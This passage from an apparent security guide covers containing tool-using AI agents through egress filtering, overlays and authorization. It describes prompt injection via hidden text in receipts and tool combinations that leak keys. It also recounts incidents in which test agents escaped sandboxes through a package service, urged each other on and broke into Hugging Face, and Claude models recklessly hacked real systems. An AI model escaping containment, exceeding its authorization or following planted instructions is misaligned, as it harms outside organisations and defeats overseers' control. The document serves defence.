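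With single-packet authorization, by contrast, an attacker who knows the server's address, the port that receives the packets and the complete source code of the program that checks them still cannot connect without the key. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so an attacker making a billion guesses a second would need more than 10²¹ years on average to find it. The key is also easy to replace, whereas a new port number has to be kept from every scanner on the internet.

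If the company published its network diagram, the unusual port would give no protection, but the cryptographic check would be as strong as before. People tend to combine two effects when they call a server "invisible". The server's silence makes it harder to discover, but this is obscurity and may fail as soon as somebody reads a certificate log. The check also keeps strangers away from the server's code, even if they know about the server.

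The objection does apply to companies that assume a hidden server is safe and neglect its other defences. A key can leak, and the program that checks it can have a flaw.

### When one shared entry point is better

Suppose an intruder can reach all 60 services at the company with the expenses agent. Let *p* be the chance that the intruder finds a usable flaw in any one service during a year, and assume that the flaws are independent. The chance of getting into at least one of *n* services is:

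1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 1% and 60 services, this comes to about 45%. The company then puts all 60 behind an access broker that has a 5% chance of failing in the same year. (The 1% and 5% are invented, because nobody has measured them for tool servers.) If the services keep their own checks, the intruder has to get past the broker and then find a flaw in a service, and the chance of both is about 2%.

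But if the teams stop checking callers because their services are now hidden, an intruder who gets past the broker has all 60. The chance of losing any service is 5%, still far below 45%, but the average number lost in a year rises from 0.6 to 3. By that measure, the broker is worthwhile only if it is less likely to fail than a single service was before.

Flaws in real services are often related because many services use the same libraries, and a flaw in one library can expose all 60 at once. This strengthens the case for a shared entry point, but only if the company patches the broker quickly; GlobalProtect users, for example, had four days to patch.

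A company with dozens of unevenly patched tool servers has much to gain from hiding them, but one with a single well-maintained public server may gain little, and a conventional VPN could even add risk. If that server was the only way in from the internet, a flaw in the VPN would give an attacker a new route into the internal network.

What an attacker gains by compromising the entry point depends on what it controlled. An attacker who gets through a VPN in front of a flat network can connect to all 60 services. One who impersonates a single user of a zero trust access service can reach only what that user could. One who takes over an overlay's controller may be able to grant themselves a path to everything.

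In all three cases, the ledger can still reject an intruder if it checks access tokens itself. A flaw like Zscaler's, where the broker accepts forged statements about identity, would not get an attacker past a ledger that verifies its own tokens properly. But if an attacker takes over the identity provider that issues both the broker's logins and the ledger's tokens, both checks fail.

### Tools that cannot be hidden

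Some tool servers are meant to serve clients that their operators don't know in advance. Zhou and colleagues attribute the spread of automatic client registration to this need, because an operator can't enrol every desktop application, code editor and cloud-hosted agent by hand. An online workspace that lets customers connect any agent they like has to keep its tool server and login pages public.

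The 119 servers with OAuth flaws all accepted automatic registration, so many of them probably belong to this group. Hiding is therefore least practical for these servers, and their operators have to repair the logins instead. Zhou and colleagues recommend accepting only approved return addresses, requiring PKCE and showing the return address on the consent page.

The currency API and the model provider's API also have to stay public, since they serve customers everywhere and the company with the expenses agent doesn't run them. The company can hide the receipt store, the staff directory and the ledger because it knows who calls them. A tool server with both kinds of caller is often worth splitting. If suppliers use one tool to check on invoices and administrators use another to change payment details, the company can leave the first on a public server and move the second to a hidden one.

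## When an authorised agent misuses its access

The company can know which programs call the ledger without knowing whether a particular call is part of the expenses agent's job. Text planted in a receipt may have misled the agent, or the agent may be doing a legitimate task in a way its operator has forbidden. In both cases, the ledger receives a well-formed request from an approved caller with a genuine certificate and a valid token.

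### Why authentication can't detect misuse

Security researchers call a program a confused deputy if an attacker can trick it into misusing its own authority. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agent security, credits the idea to a 1988 paper by Hardy and applies it to agents that call tools. The expenses agent becomes a confused deputy when it follows instructions hidden in a receipt.

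In older cases, the confusion is over which party the program is acting for, but *Silent Egress* (2026) explains that with an agent, it is over what that party wanted. If an employee asks the agent to read a web page that contains instructions, the agent can't reliably distinguish those instructions from the employee's request. Checking the employee's identity more carefully doesn't help, because the agent is working for that employee. The attacker also needs less knowledge than in an ordinary attack. A plain-language request for the staff list may be enough, since the model chooses the tool and fills in its inputs.

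*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) traces the problem to the context window, the text a model works from, which holds both the user's instructions and the contents of any file the agent reads. In one of its tests, the user asks the agent to delete something, and hidden text in a document substitutes a different target. The resulting call is still a deletion, so a rule that allows deletion would permit it, and a rule that forbids deletion would also block the user's original request.

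*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the attacker as the real initiator of such an attack, acting with the user's authority. The ledger's log would therefore record the agent and perhaps the employee, but not the author of the receipt. The paper argues that filtering out malicious text treats only the symptom, and that limiting the agent's authority deals with only part of the cause if nobody tracks the influence of untrusted text. This is a fair criticism of overlays, network filters and token checks, which all limit authority.

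Some leaks happen without an attacker. The same set of tests includes 22 tasks in which the user asks the agent to email, upload or copy something through Google's office tools. The request is reasonable, but the material contains passwords or keys in plain text, and the agent sends them along with the rest. Every identity check would pass, because an authorised user asked an authorised agent to use a permitted tool.

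Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job* compares an agent that drifts from its operator's intent to an insider attack, and calls the two indistinguishable. That is true of the data available to a tool server. The agent's operator can also see the model's written reasoning and the documents it read before making a call, so misuse may be easier to notice in those records than on the network.

Another response, similar to Hardt's one-time payment permission, is to authorise the task as well as the caller. agenticmesh, in *Anthropic's Zero Trust Agents*, proposes short-lived grants that each cover a single operation, such as validating invoice 123. For each claim, the expenses agent might receive one grant to read an employee's directory entry and another to post one payment. Hidden text could no longer make it copy the whole directory. But the system that issues the grants needs a trustworthy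 source for the details. If it takes the amount from the receipt, a forged receipt will produce a valid grant for the wrong amount.

### Two permitted tools can combine into a leak

Suppose a customer-support agent has the two tools from Abrams's example of tool chaining, one to read customer records and one to send email. If a complaint contains hidden instructions to email the last 100 customers' details to an outside address, and the agent follows them, the database and the mail server each receive a request that their own rules permit.

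*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, gives this pairing of a database and an email tool as an example. It also describes a real case, the GitHub MCP Data Heist, in which an attacker combined a file reader with a network tool to take data from private repositories.

The software developer Simon Willison, quoted by agenticmesh, says an agent is dangerous when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) searched 12,230 tools from 1,360 MCP servers for these capabilities. A language model first picked out 5,666 tools that seemed risky from their descriptions. The researchers then tested these and, after three people reviewed the results, confirmed that 1,062 had at least one of the three capabilities.

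| Confirmed capabilities | Tools |
|---|---|
| Reads outside content only | 472 |
| Reads private data only | 391 |
| Sends data out only | 180 |
| Two of the three | 17 |
| All three | 2 |

A company that reviews tools one at a time would therefore find only two that could complete the attack alone. The danger usually comes from an agent's combination of tools. Zhao and colleagues built ten such combinations, and nine leaked data. The attack also worked on five of the seven language models they tried and in all five client applications. In their main example, a user asks only for recent social media posts about a conference. One post contains instructions that lead the agent to read a local configuration file holding API keys and email it to the attacker.

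The servers in the survey came in packages that users typically run on their own machines, so a firewall could not stop the agent from reading the configuration file. It could only block the outgoing email, and the agent is allowed to send email.

The support agent's operator could restrict the email tool to the address of the customer who complained, and a gateway can enforce this rule by checking the tool's arguments. That would stop the leak while still letting the agent do its job. A broader rule could block outgoing email once the agent has read any customer record, but it would also block most legitimate replies. Scanning outgoing messages for customer data is less reliable because, as *MCP-38* points out, an attacker can have the agent encode the data, compress it or split it across several channels.

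Network policy is most useful before the agent runs. An overlay's dial policies and a network filter's rules both record which services each agent can contact. The company can compare that record with the three conditions and refuse to let one agent meet all of them. The company also has to check local tools and any service that can do more than its name suggests.

### Transitive reach

Basta and colleagues measured transitive reach for the university's machines. The same measure is useful for agents if it also counts what an agent could reach by misusing a permitted service without taking it over. *SoK* (2025), a review of trust and authorisation in agents, describes a similar measure called the "blast radius", which is the set of all resources a program can reach in a graph of permissions.

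In such a graph, an arrow from one program to another means that the first may open a connection to the second. The company's filter lets the expenses agent contact three internal services. Suppose the receipt store can contact 20 others, as well as the internet, because it fetches images from web addresses:

```
expenses agent --> staff directory
expenses agent --> accounts ledger
expenses agent --> receipt store --> 20 other internal services
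                                 --> the public internet
```

Suppose the directory, the ledger and the 20 other services can't contact anything further. The currency API and the model provider are left out here, since the agent contacts them directly anyway. The company then cuts the receipt store's outbound access and has employees upload images instead.

| | Before the cut | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
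| Direct reach, internal services | 3 | 3 |
| Further services through the receipt store | 20 | 0 |
| Transitive reach, internal services | 23 | 3 |
| Internet access through the receipt store | Any address | None |

The agent's own permissions are the same before and after. An auditor who checked only those permissions would have reported three services both times and missed the open route to the internet.

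Twenty-three is also a low estimate, because in a real network some of the 20 services would have connections of their own, as the university's shared services did.

Some connections are easier to misuse than others. To use the receipt store's connections to the 20 internal services, an attacker might have to find a flaw and take over the machine. But if the store has a tool that fetches any web address, the agent can get data in and out through that tool without exploiting a flaw. A company with limited time should therefore start with services that make requests on a caller's behalf.

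The attacker's chance of taking over a service is hard to estimate, but the company can cut unneeded connections without an estimate. If a takeover would expose 20 further services through those connections, a 5% yearly chance of takeover exposes an average of 1 further service a year, and a 50% chance exposes 10. Cutting the connections reduces the average to zero in both cases.

A map of network connections can still miss some routes an attacker could use. Taipale and Lainio (2026), in *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation*, draw a separate graph for credentials, in which an arrow means that taking over one program yields valid credentials for another. They point out that two network segments may trust the same credential issuer, so an attacker who takes over that issuer can log in to services in both segments if there is a way to connect to them. In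 simulations based on recorded service traffic, dividing the services among several independent issuers lowered the expected damage by up to 36%. Taipale and Lainio invented the probabilities of compromise, so the figure illustrates the possible benefit of separation but doesn't predict how much a particular company would gain.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws, with some of its usual safeguards turned off. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments with no direct internet access.

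The sandboxes could, however, contact an internal package service, from which agents installed software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that this service, a copy of JFrog's Artifactory, had internet access so that it could download packages. Although the agents couldn't connect to the internet directly, they could reach it through this service.

Trouble with the service began two months earlier. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent that left a note there on 12 May, asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and replied, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. They posted with a shared login that OpenAI had issued for installing packages, so they didn't need to exploit a flaw. On 26 May, agents did exploit a flaw to make the service contact the internet for them.

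On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had caused an outage, OpenAI took the service offline. It removed the shared login from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable routes it knew about and rebuilt the service. Testing resumed on 7 July. The main events after that were:

- **8 July:** Agents regained internet access through the rebuilt package service by exploiting a different, previously unknown flaw.
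- **9 July:** An agent tried to reach the internet directly, and OpenAI's outbound controls refused the connection. The agent then got out through the package service.
- **11–13 July:** Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by an AI agent system, without yet knowing whose it was.
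- **19–20 July:** A security alert led OpenAI to investigate, and it connected the activity to Hugging Face.
- **21 July:** OpenAI disclosed its involvement.

No outsider had misled the agents. Many were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

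Some agents recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. One described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized", then returned to finding a solution. Agents also influenced each other. When one hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another posted a message that told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. This message worked much as hidden text in a receipt might, except that the agent that wrote it was pursuing a task OpenAI had set.

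The incident combines misuse of valid access with ordinary hacking. The agents sent their first messages using legitimate access, but needed software flaws to reach the internet and stolen or exposed credentials to get into Hugging Face. A stricter login at the package service might have kept out strangers, but OpenAI had deliberately given the agents access.

### The network changes OpenAI announced

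OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, concludes that blocking direct internet access is insufficient when a workload can reach and exploit shared services that provide "transitive paths" out. It announces four main changes to the network around its research systems:

- **Fewer destinations.** Workloads may contact only a tightly controlled set of approved addresses. OpenAI is also limiting alternative routes through shared services, cloud infrastructure and private network links.
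- **No transitive internet access for high-risk workloads.** Technical controls prohibit these workloads from reaching the internet either directly or through another service. They may use only a cached internet service, and only where a specific workflow needs it.
- **Two independent isolation layers.** One set of network controls operates at the sandbox and a separate set at the cluster, the larger group of machines on which the sandboxes run.
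- **Hardened shared services.** OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing any service that workloads can still contact, so that none offers an easier way around the boundary.

OpenAI is also adding controls to stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries. It is adding them because, on 19 July, the agents gained administrator access to a research cluster and used stolen credentials to create public entry points in OpenAI's cloud network.

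The cached internet service is the exception to watch, because it is another shared service connected to the outside. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated workload used the web cache OpenAI had at the time to create a repository on Hugging Face and run a relay there. OpenAI has no evidence that this contributed to the July intrusion, but the incident shows that a service meant for lookups can also carry data and commands out. The replacement will need to refuse requests that write to outside sites.

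The two layers must not share a flaw or an administrator account, because an attacker could then defeat both at once. OpenAI calls for this kind of independence among its controls in general and plans to have its own models test the boundaries regularly.

### What other controls would have changed

Nobody has rerun the incident with different controls, so it is only possible to infer from the published accounts what each would have done.

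Network segmentation was already in use. According to OpenAI's report, its outbound controls blocked the direct connection on 9 July. This contradicts Aviatrix, which sells network security for cloud systems and writes that the agents didn't have to break a network-layer control "because none existed". The weak point was the package service, which had far more internet access than it needed.

A filter on the package service's own outbound traffic would probably have made the biggest difference. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) recommends limiting such a service to the package registries it uses, advice that doesn't depend on the software development platform GitLab sells. With that limit, agents that took over the service could have reached little beyond those registries. They might still have smuggled data out through a registry that accepts uploads,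 but a direct attack on Hugging Face by that route would have been much harder. GitLab also advises companies to treat any internal service that an untrusted workload can reach as if it were exposed to the internet. OpenAI would then have had to patch and monitor its package service like a public server.

Checks made after an agent connects might have stopped some of the earlier misuse. The package service had permission levels, but in June a flaw let agents turn ordinary access into administrator access. A separate gateway in front of the service could have allowed only the requests needed to download packages. GitLab suggests blocking the administrative, configuration and token-refresh routes, which a program that only downloads files never needs. Blocking them would probably have stopped the June attack and might also have made the messages harder to post, though METR notes that agents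 could see each other's package installations even before they began to communicate on purpose.

The same gateway may not have prevented the escape. A package service normally fetches files from outside, so the gateway would also have had to check which outside source each request led to. After the July outage, OpenAI blocked known vulnerable routes and restricted the types of requests, and agents were back on the internet by 8 July.

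An overlay that authenticated every agent before connecting it would have left the same opening. The agents needed packages, so an administrator would have allowed them to dial the package service, and the controller would have approved each connection. The service would also have needed an ordinary route to public registries, which the overlay wouldn't have controlled.

On 19 July, agents spread inside OpenAI from the package service to the machine it ran on, and then to the cluster's controls and a store of secrets. An overlay that let the package service connect only to what it needed might still have limited this spread by removing some of the routes. It wouldn't have removed routes that the machine's own identity was allowed to use, because an attacker with full control of a machine can use the identities stored there.

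Hugging Face, which already had an overlay, provides more direct evidence. Its supplier, Tailscale (2026), reports that the intruder found a reusable key for adding automated test machines to the network and used it over several days to enrol 181 machines, each with all the access of a test machine. The key was valid, so the overlay followed its policy correctly when it connected them. Tailscale says nobody found or exploited a flaw in its product, but accepts that the product should have prevented this anyway.

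OpenZiti's usual enrolment token works only once, so it would have admitted at most one of those machines. Tailscale also offers single-use keys, but recommends going further and having the cloud platform confirm each test machine's identity with a short-lived token. An intruder would then have no long-lived key to copy to a machine elsewhere. Tailscale adds that a company can record connections at both ends, so an intruder who turns off logging on one machine still appears in the records of the machines contacted from it.

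An intruder who stays on an approved machine is harder to stop, as with Hardt's non-exportable keys. The agents had full control of at least one Hugging Face production server, so they could have used whatever access the overlay gave that server without enrolling anything.

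## Public tools and the agent's other routes out

Even on an overlay, the expenses agent keeps its ordinary internet route to the currency API and its model provider. If nobody has restricted that route, hidden text in a receipt can still lead the agent to send the staff directory to any web address. The overlay's controller can't block the transfer, because the agent's machine never requests a path from it.

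An overlay network can keep an agent away from services that are reachable only through the overlay, but not from the rest of the internet if the agent's machine has an ordinary connection. Overlay vendors sometimes make broader claims. NetFoundry's *AI Agents, Without the Operational and Security Headaches* claims that a compromised agent can use only its authorised tools "because there's no network path to anything else". NetFoundry's chief executive, Galeal Zino, says in a March 2026 company announcement that agents "do not get any network access". The announcement also recommends firewalls that refuse all inbound connections, but these don't stop an agent from leaking data over an outbound connection.

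An overlay therefore controls who reaches the services on it. It confines the agent only if the company also closes the agent's other routes.

### Closing the ordinary route

Under default-deny egress, a firewall blocks every outbound connection from the agent's machine except those to a short list of addresses. For the expenses agent, the list could contain the overlay's controller, its two edge routers and a proxy that makes web requests on the agent's behalf. The proxy would permit only the currency API and the model provider's API. The firewall would block connections to anything other than these four addresses, even if nobody had noticed that the agent was misbehaving.

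An agent can also send data out through DNS lookups. A DNS query can carry a small amount of data in the name being looked up, and an ordinary DNS server will forward that query to whoever runs the domain. Microsoft's *Control egress*, which documents outbound rules for sandboxes on the Azure cloud, describes a mode that blocks all traffic except web requests and traffic to Azure's DNS service. The company running the agent can reduce the risk by having the proxy look up public names, so that the agent's machine doesn't need to.

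These rules are a form of network segmentation, so a company that wants an overlay to contain an agent needs segmentation around at least that agent's machine, though not around the rest of its network. NetFoundry describes shrinking the firewall rule to a single outbound destination. If a company applied such a rule to the agent's machine, NetFoundry's claim about network paths would be much closer to the truth, but the agent would lose its public tools unless the company gave it a controlled way to reach them.

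The filter also has to be somewhere the agent can't change or avoid it. Programs often find a proxy through a setting on their own machine, and a program that ignores the setting connects directly. Imam (2026) makes the same point in *Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress* about checks in the agent's code, which work only for calls that go through that code. A new software library may make its own connections that bypass the checks.

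HKU SPACE's *Control which domains your AI agents can access* describes a design on Amazon's cloud that avoids this problem. The agent's web browser runs in a private subnet with no direct internet access, and its traffic leaves through a separate firewall. The filter can also run on the same machine as the agent's sandbox, as the proxy does in Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026). That proxy runs outside the sandbox, so an agent would have to break out before it could interfere with the proxy.

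### Filtering by address, domain or request

An egress allowlist can match the destination's IP address, its domain name, or the contents of each request. The table shows how a company might permit the currency API in each case, using an invented address and domain.

| The filter matches | Rule for the currency API | What the rule also permits |
|---|---|---|
| IP address and port | 203.0.113.10, port 443 | Any other site at that address |
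| Domain | `rates.example.com` | Any account and any request at that domain |
| Full request | `GET rates.example.com/latest` | Data hidden inside a permitted request |

Address rules work well for the overlay's controller and routers, because the company knows their addresses and they do only one job. They work less well for public services, whose providers may change addresses without notice. Many providers also use content delivery networks, where thousands of unrelated sites can share an address.

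A domain filter matches a service's name, so it still works when the service's address changes. If the agent uses a proxy, its connection request includes the hostname. A firewall without a proxy can usually read the name at the start of the TLS handshake, before encryption begins. Blaxel's *How to add outbound allow-listing and egress control to an agent sandbox* warns that a newer TLS feature, Encrypted Client Hello, hides the name from such a firewall. The firewall can refuse connections whose names it can't read, but this may block some legitimate ones. A hijacked agent could also put a permitted name in the handshake while connecting to a different address, so the filter should look up the name itself and connect only to the address it finds.

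The proxy has to decrypt a request to read all of it. It presents its own certificate, which the agent's client must trust, and opens a second encrypted connection to the real destination. Microsoft's sandbox rules can then match the host, the path and the method, so a rule could let the agent fetch exchange rates but not upload anything. This makes leaks harder but still possible, because an agent can put data into the address of a page it fetches.

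Google's *Agent Gateway egress from Agent Runtime to external MCP* describes an outbound proxy that reads MCP calls. Its rules can name individual tools or permit only tools labelled "read-only". In Google's example, however, a script generates the file of labels from the tool server's own description of its tools. A rule based on that label is only as reliable as the server's description, so it is safer to list the permitted tools by name after somebody has checked what they do.

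Decryption can also cause outages. Aviatrix, which sells such a product, warns that decrypting all traffic from Azure's hosted agents breaks the platform's own connections, including those that fetch login tokens and container images. Those destinations have to be exempt, so their traffic goes uninspected. Microsoft advises customers to choose the lowest level of inspection that supports their rules, but in its sandboxes, default deny works only with full inspection. If a customer sets inspection to "None", traffic bypasses the egress policy.

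### Other customers on an allowed domain

Microsoft's sample policy denies everything except `*.github.com`. GitHub stores many customers' code under the same few host names. A company might add this rule so that an agent can read the company's own repositories, but the rule also lets the agent write to an attacker's repository. The agent would need a login for that repository, which the attacker could supply in the hidden text.

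A full-request filter can often tell the accounts apart at GitHub, because most requests to its API include the owner's name in the path. At other services, only the credential identifies the account. For example, a receipt could contain an attacker's API key for the model provider that the expenses agent uses, with instructions to upload the staff directory under that key. The upload would have the same host, path and method as a legitimate request, but the data would end up in the attacker's account.

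The proxy can prevent this if it controls the credential. In the design Cloudflare announced in April 2026, the company running the agent writes a short program for each permitted host, and that program can add the company's secret key to every outgoing request, as some MCP gateways do. If the program also overwrites any key the agent supplied, the staff directory goes to the company's own account with the model provider. Microsoft's sandbox rules can change headers in the same way.

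That still leaves services where the company's own account can publish to strangers, such as a public code repository. Palantir's *Configure network egress* warns that attackers can abuse even a trusted outside system, and recommends that a trusted group review every change to the rules. (Palantir's platform is also called Foundry but is unrelated to Microsoft's.) To change the destination of a Palantir policy, an administrator has to revoke the policy and request a new one, so nobody can redirect a policy after it has been approved.

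### Outbound policies in Microsoft Foundry

Microsoft Foundry is a platform for building and hosting AI agents. In September 2026, Imam published a walkthrough of its new outbound controls, which were still in preview. The example is an invoice agent that needs two APIs to look up vendors and check payment records. If a document contains a link to an unfamiliar upload site, the agent might follow it.

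The customer writes a policy with a default action of "Deny" and two rules, each permitting one exact host name. Imam recommends exact names over wildcards so a reviewer can see what the policy permits without working out what a pattern covers. The customer attaches the policy to the agent's definition on the platform, so the rules don't depend on the agent's code.

The policy starts in Audit mode, which lets the customer observe the agent's calls before the platform blocks any. The customer then switches to Enforced mode, in which the platform refuses calls to destinations that the rules don't allow. In this mode, the customer tests one call that should succeed and one that should fail.

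The sample policy's default action is "Deny", and the wider policy that contains the egress rules is in "Blocking" mode. But the egress section itself is in Audit mode, so the agent can still connect anywhere. An auditor who noticed only the first two settings would wrongly conclude that the agent was confined.

Google recommends the same sequence for its own gateway, with a dry run before enforcement. Its dry-run configuration lets requests through if the authorisation service fails or takes longer than a second to respond. This is sensible during a trial, but a company that copied the setting into its enforced policy would lose the protection whenever the service failed or was slow.

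Foundry's controls have other limits. Microsoft doesn't intend the preview for production use and offers no guarantee of service. Microsoft separately permits the connections that the platform needs, so even in Enforced mode the agent's environment isn't completely cut off. The rules in Imam's example match only host names, so they can't distinguish between customers of a shared service.

Agents from the same vendor can differ in whether they block outbound traffic by default. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which helps engineers keep cloud systems running, allows all outbound traffic by default. The customer can instead limit traffic to an allowlist of hosts or send all of it through its own virtual network.

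A control that handles every request can also stop an agent sooner than a change of permissions can. Wiggers (2026), in *Five Questions, Five Drills*, built a small insurance-claims agent with a Foundry model and withdrew its permission to read a storage account while it was running. The agent could still read the account for another 60 seconds, and did so six times. Microsoft warns that such changes can take up to ten minutes to take effect. Wiggers also sent all the agent's model calls through a gateway that checks each one against a list of disabled agents. An agent on that list can't call its model to choose a next step, though any program it has already started may keep running.

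### When the agent runs in the provider's cloud

Sometimes the model provider hosts the agent, and the agent needs to reach a tool server, such as the ledger, inside the company's private network. The company usually can't put its own firewall around the agent, so it has to decide how to let the agent's calls in.

A public endpoint is the simplest option. The ledger gets an address on the internet, and the hosted agent calls it like any other remote tool server. But anyone else can probe it, and the company has to patch it as quickly as any public website. A firewall could accept only the provider's IP addresses, but other customers' agents may call from the same addresses. An attacker with an account at the provider might therefore get past the firewall, so the ledger still has to check access tokens.

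A site-to-site VPN joins the provider's network to the company's over an encrypted link, so the ledger needs no public address. NetFoundry objects that this undoes the company's segmentation and brings the provider's cloud into the scope of its compliance audits. The company can preserve its segmentation with a firewall rule that limits the VPN to the ledger's address and port, but a mistake in that rule could expose whole subnets to the provider's machines.

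The third option is an outbound-only connector. It works much like OpenZiti's hosting software but connects to the model provider instead of an overlay router. InfoQ (2026) reported in May that Anthropic had released one, called MCP tunnels, as a research preview.

Anthropic's *MCP tunnels* describes two programs that a company runs to let a hosted agent reach its tool servers. The first, from Cloudflare, connects to Cloudflare's network and keeps the connection open. When the agent calls a tool, the call travels over this connection to the second program, a proxy from Anthropic. The proxy decrypts the call, checks that the destination is in a permitted range of addresses, and forwards the call to the right tool server. Only the company has the proxy's private key, so Cloudflare can't read the calls, but it can see their timing and volume and the public address they come from.

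OpenAI's *Secure MCP Tunnel* describes a client that repeatedly checks OpenAI for waiting calls over ordinary HTTPS, passes them to the private tool server and posts the replies. The tunnel can also give agents access to private web services that don't use MCP. For these services, the company lists the permitted targets and methods, and the agent can't choose any other host.

Of the three, a connector is usually the best choice for a private tool server, because it needs neither a public address nor a link between whole networks. But it doesn't control what the agent may do once a call arrives. Anthropic says its tunnel doesn't log in to the tool servers behind it, and tells customers to require OAuth on each one. It also warns that an attacker who stole the tunnel's token and one of its private keys could impersonate the proxy and read the calls, including any access tokens in them.

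The connector's host also needs its own filter. By default, Anthropic's proxy can connect to any private IPv4 address, although it forwards calls only along the routes the company configured. An attacker who took over the proxy or changed its configuration could use it to reach the rest of the network. A firewall rule that lets the host reach only the ledger would limit the damage.

Connectors are also a reason to restrict outbound traffic everywhere else. If an agent inside the company has open internet access, hidden instructions could lead it to start a tunnel to an attacker's account, and a firewall that blocks only inbound connections wouldn't stop it. A domain allowlist may not stop it either, because OpenAI's client normally connects to `api.openai.com`, the same host that programs contact to use OpenAI's models. A rule that allows this domain for the models would also allow a tunnel.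 A rule that checks the full request could block the path that the tunnel uses, and the company should let only the connector's own host use that path.

A company that uses several model providers may need a different connector for each. NetFoundry argues that a single overlay could replace these connectors and give every agent the same kind of identity. That would be convenient, but the company can't install overlay software in a provider's cloud. A hosted agent can therefore join the overlay only if the provider supports it or the company runs an entry point that the agent can call.

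Another option, offered by Microsoft, is to connect the hosted agent to the customer's network. Microsoft's *Set up private networking for Foundry Agent Service* explains that the customer provides a subnet in its own Azure virtual network and the platform attaches the agent's computing resources to it, with no public route out. Microsoft (2026) announced in March that this arrangement also covers connections to tool servers. The customer can then filter the agent's traffic much as if it ran the agent itself.

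### Anthropic's open test environments

A company can close only the routes it knows about. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had ever reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model working on a hacking exercise gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

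The security company Irregular had built the test environments. Anthropic told the models in its instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither company knew until the review. By the time of the report, Anthropic had made contact with two of the three affected organisations, and neither of the two had noticed the intrusion.

On 9 September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, dating from January, which its first search had missed. It had by then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity. The four incidents occurred across seven test runs and involved four models. In the incident with the most serious effect, a model got into a company's database holding several hundred rows of production data. In another, 15 real systems ran a malicious software package that a model had published.

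OpenAI's agents had exploited flaws to get out, whereas the Claude models used an open connection. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet and had taken reckless actions to complete their tasks. It still believes that none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. An overlay between the models and their practice targets wouldn't have prevented the incidents, because it would have left the ordinary internet connection in place.

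Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic now asks outside testers to run hacking evaluations with no internet access by default. The only permitted connection is to the model's own API, and testers should keep the API keys outside the environment. They should also tell the model not to use the internet, rather than that no internet is available, so that the instruction still makes sense if the isolation fails. Anthropic also now blocks all outbound traffic by default on its own computing clusters.

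### Testing the boundary from inside

Testing connections from inside an agent's environment shows what it can reach, whereas a configuration file shows only the intended setup and a port scan from the internet shows only what outsiders can reach. In Anthropic's case, one request from inside to any public website would probably have exposed the mistake. Anthropic now wants testers to confirm the isolation before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.

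The software that enforces a boundary can also fail to start. GitLab runs its coding agents in a sandbox that restricts their network access, but if the sandbox can't start, for example because the job lacks the necessary system privileges, the agent runs without it. The only sign is a warning in the job's log. Administrators can now make such jobs fail instead, though GitLab can't guarantee isolation for projects that use their own container images. GitLab recommends running a test job that tries various connections and prints the results.

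The test has to try the connection directly, because a model that refuses one request might be persuaded by different wording. When Wiggers asked the claims agent to open a salary file it had no permission to read, the model declined. Wiggers then had the test program request the file without involving the model, and the storage service rejected the request. Only the second result is evidence that the agent can't reach the file.

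For the expenses agent, somebody could run these tests from a command line inside the agent's container:

- Contact the currency API through the proxy. This should work, and if it doesn't, the failures below may only mean that the network is down.
- Contact an unlisted website, first by name and then by its numeric address, over both IPv4 and IPv6.
- Look up a name in a domain that the company controls, and check whether the query reaches that domain's DNS server.
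- Connect to the ledger at its ordinary address, without going through the overlay.
- Use a second test account to send harmless data to the model provider, and check whether it arrives there.

All of these except the first should fail. The company should repeat them whenever it changes the agent's image, the proxy or the firewall rules.

Passing these tests shows only that the tested routes are closed. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say*, Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, points out that testing can find vulnerabilities but can't prove that none exist. For example, these tests would not have found the unknown flaw in OpenAI's package service. The company running the agent therefore also has to test from the proxy and from each tool server the agent can reach, to find out where an attacker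 could go after taking one of them over.

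## Identities and rules for short-lived agents

The expenses agent has so far been one program that runs all day. Suppose the company instead starts a new copy whenever an employee submits a batch of receipts, and each copy stops after a few minutes. Every copy needs an identity and access to its tools before it can begin, and should lose both when it finishes. If a control takes ten minutes to apply a change, the copy may already have stopped. A control that can't tell two copies apart also can't keep one employee's agent away from another employee's claims.

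### Who else can use the agent's path

OpenZiti's *Zero Trust Models* lists three places where an overlay's protection can end: the application itself, the machine that hosts it, and a router on the private network. On the caller's side, this choice determines who else can use the agent's path. An identity can also be narrower than any of these.

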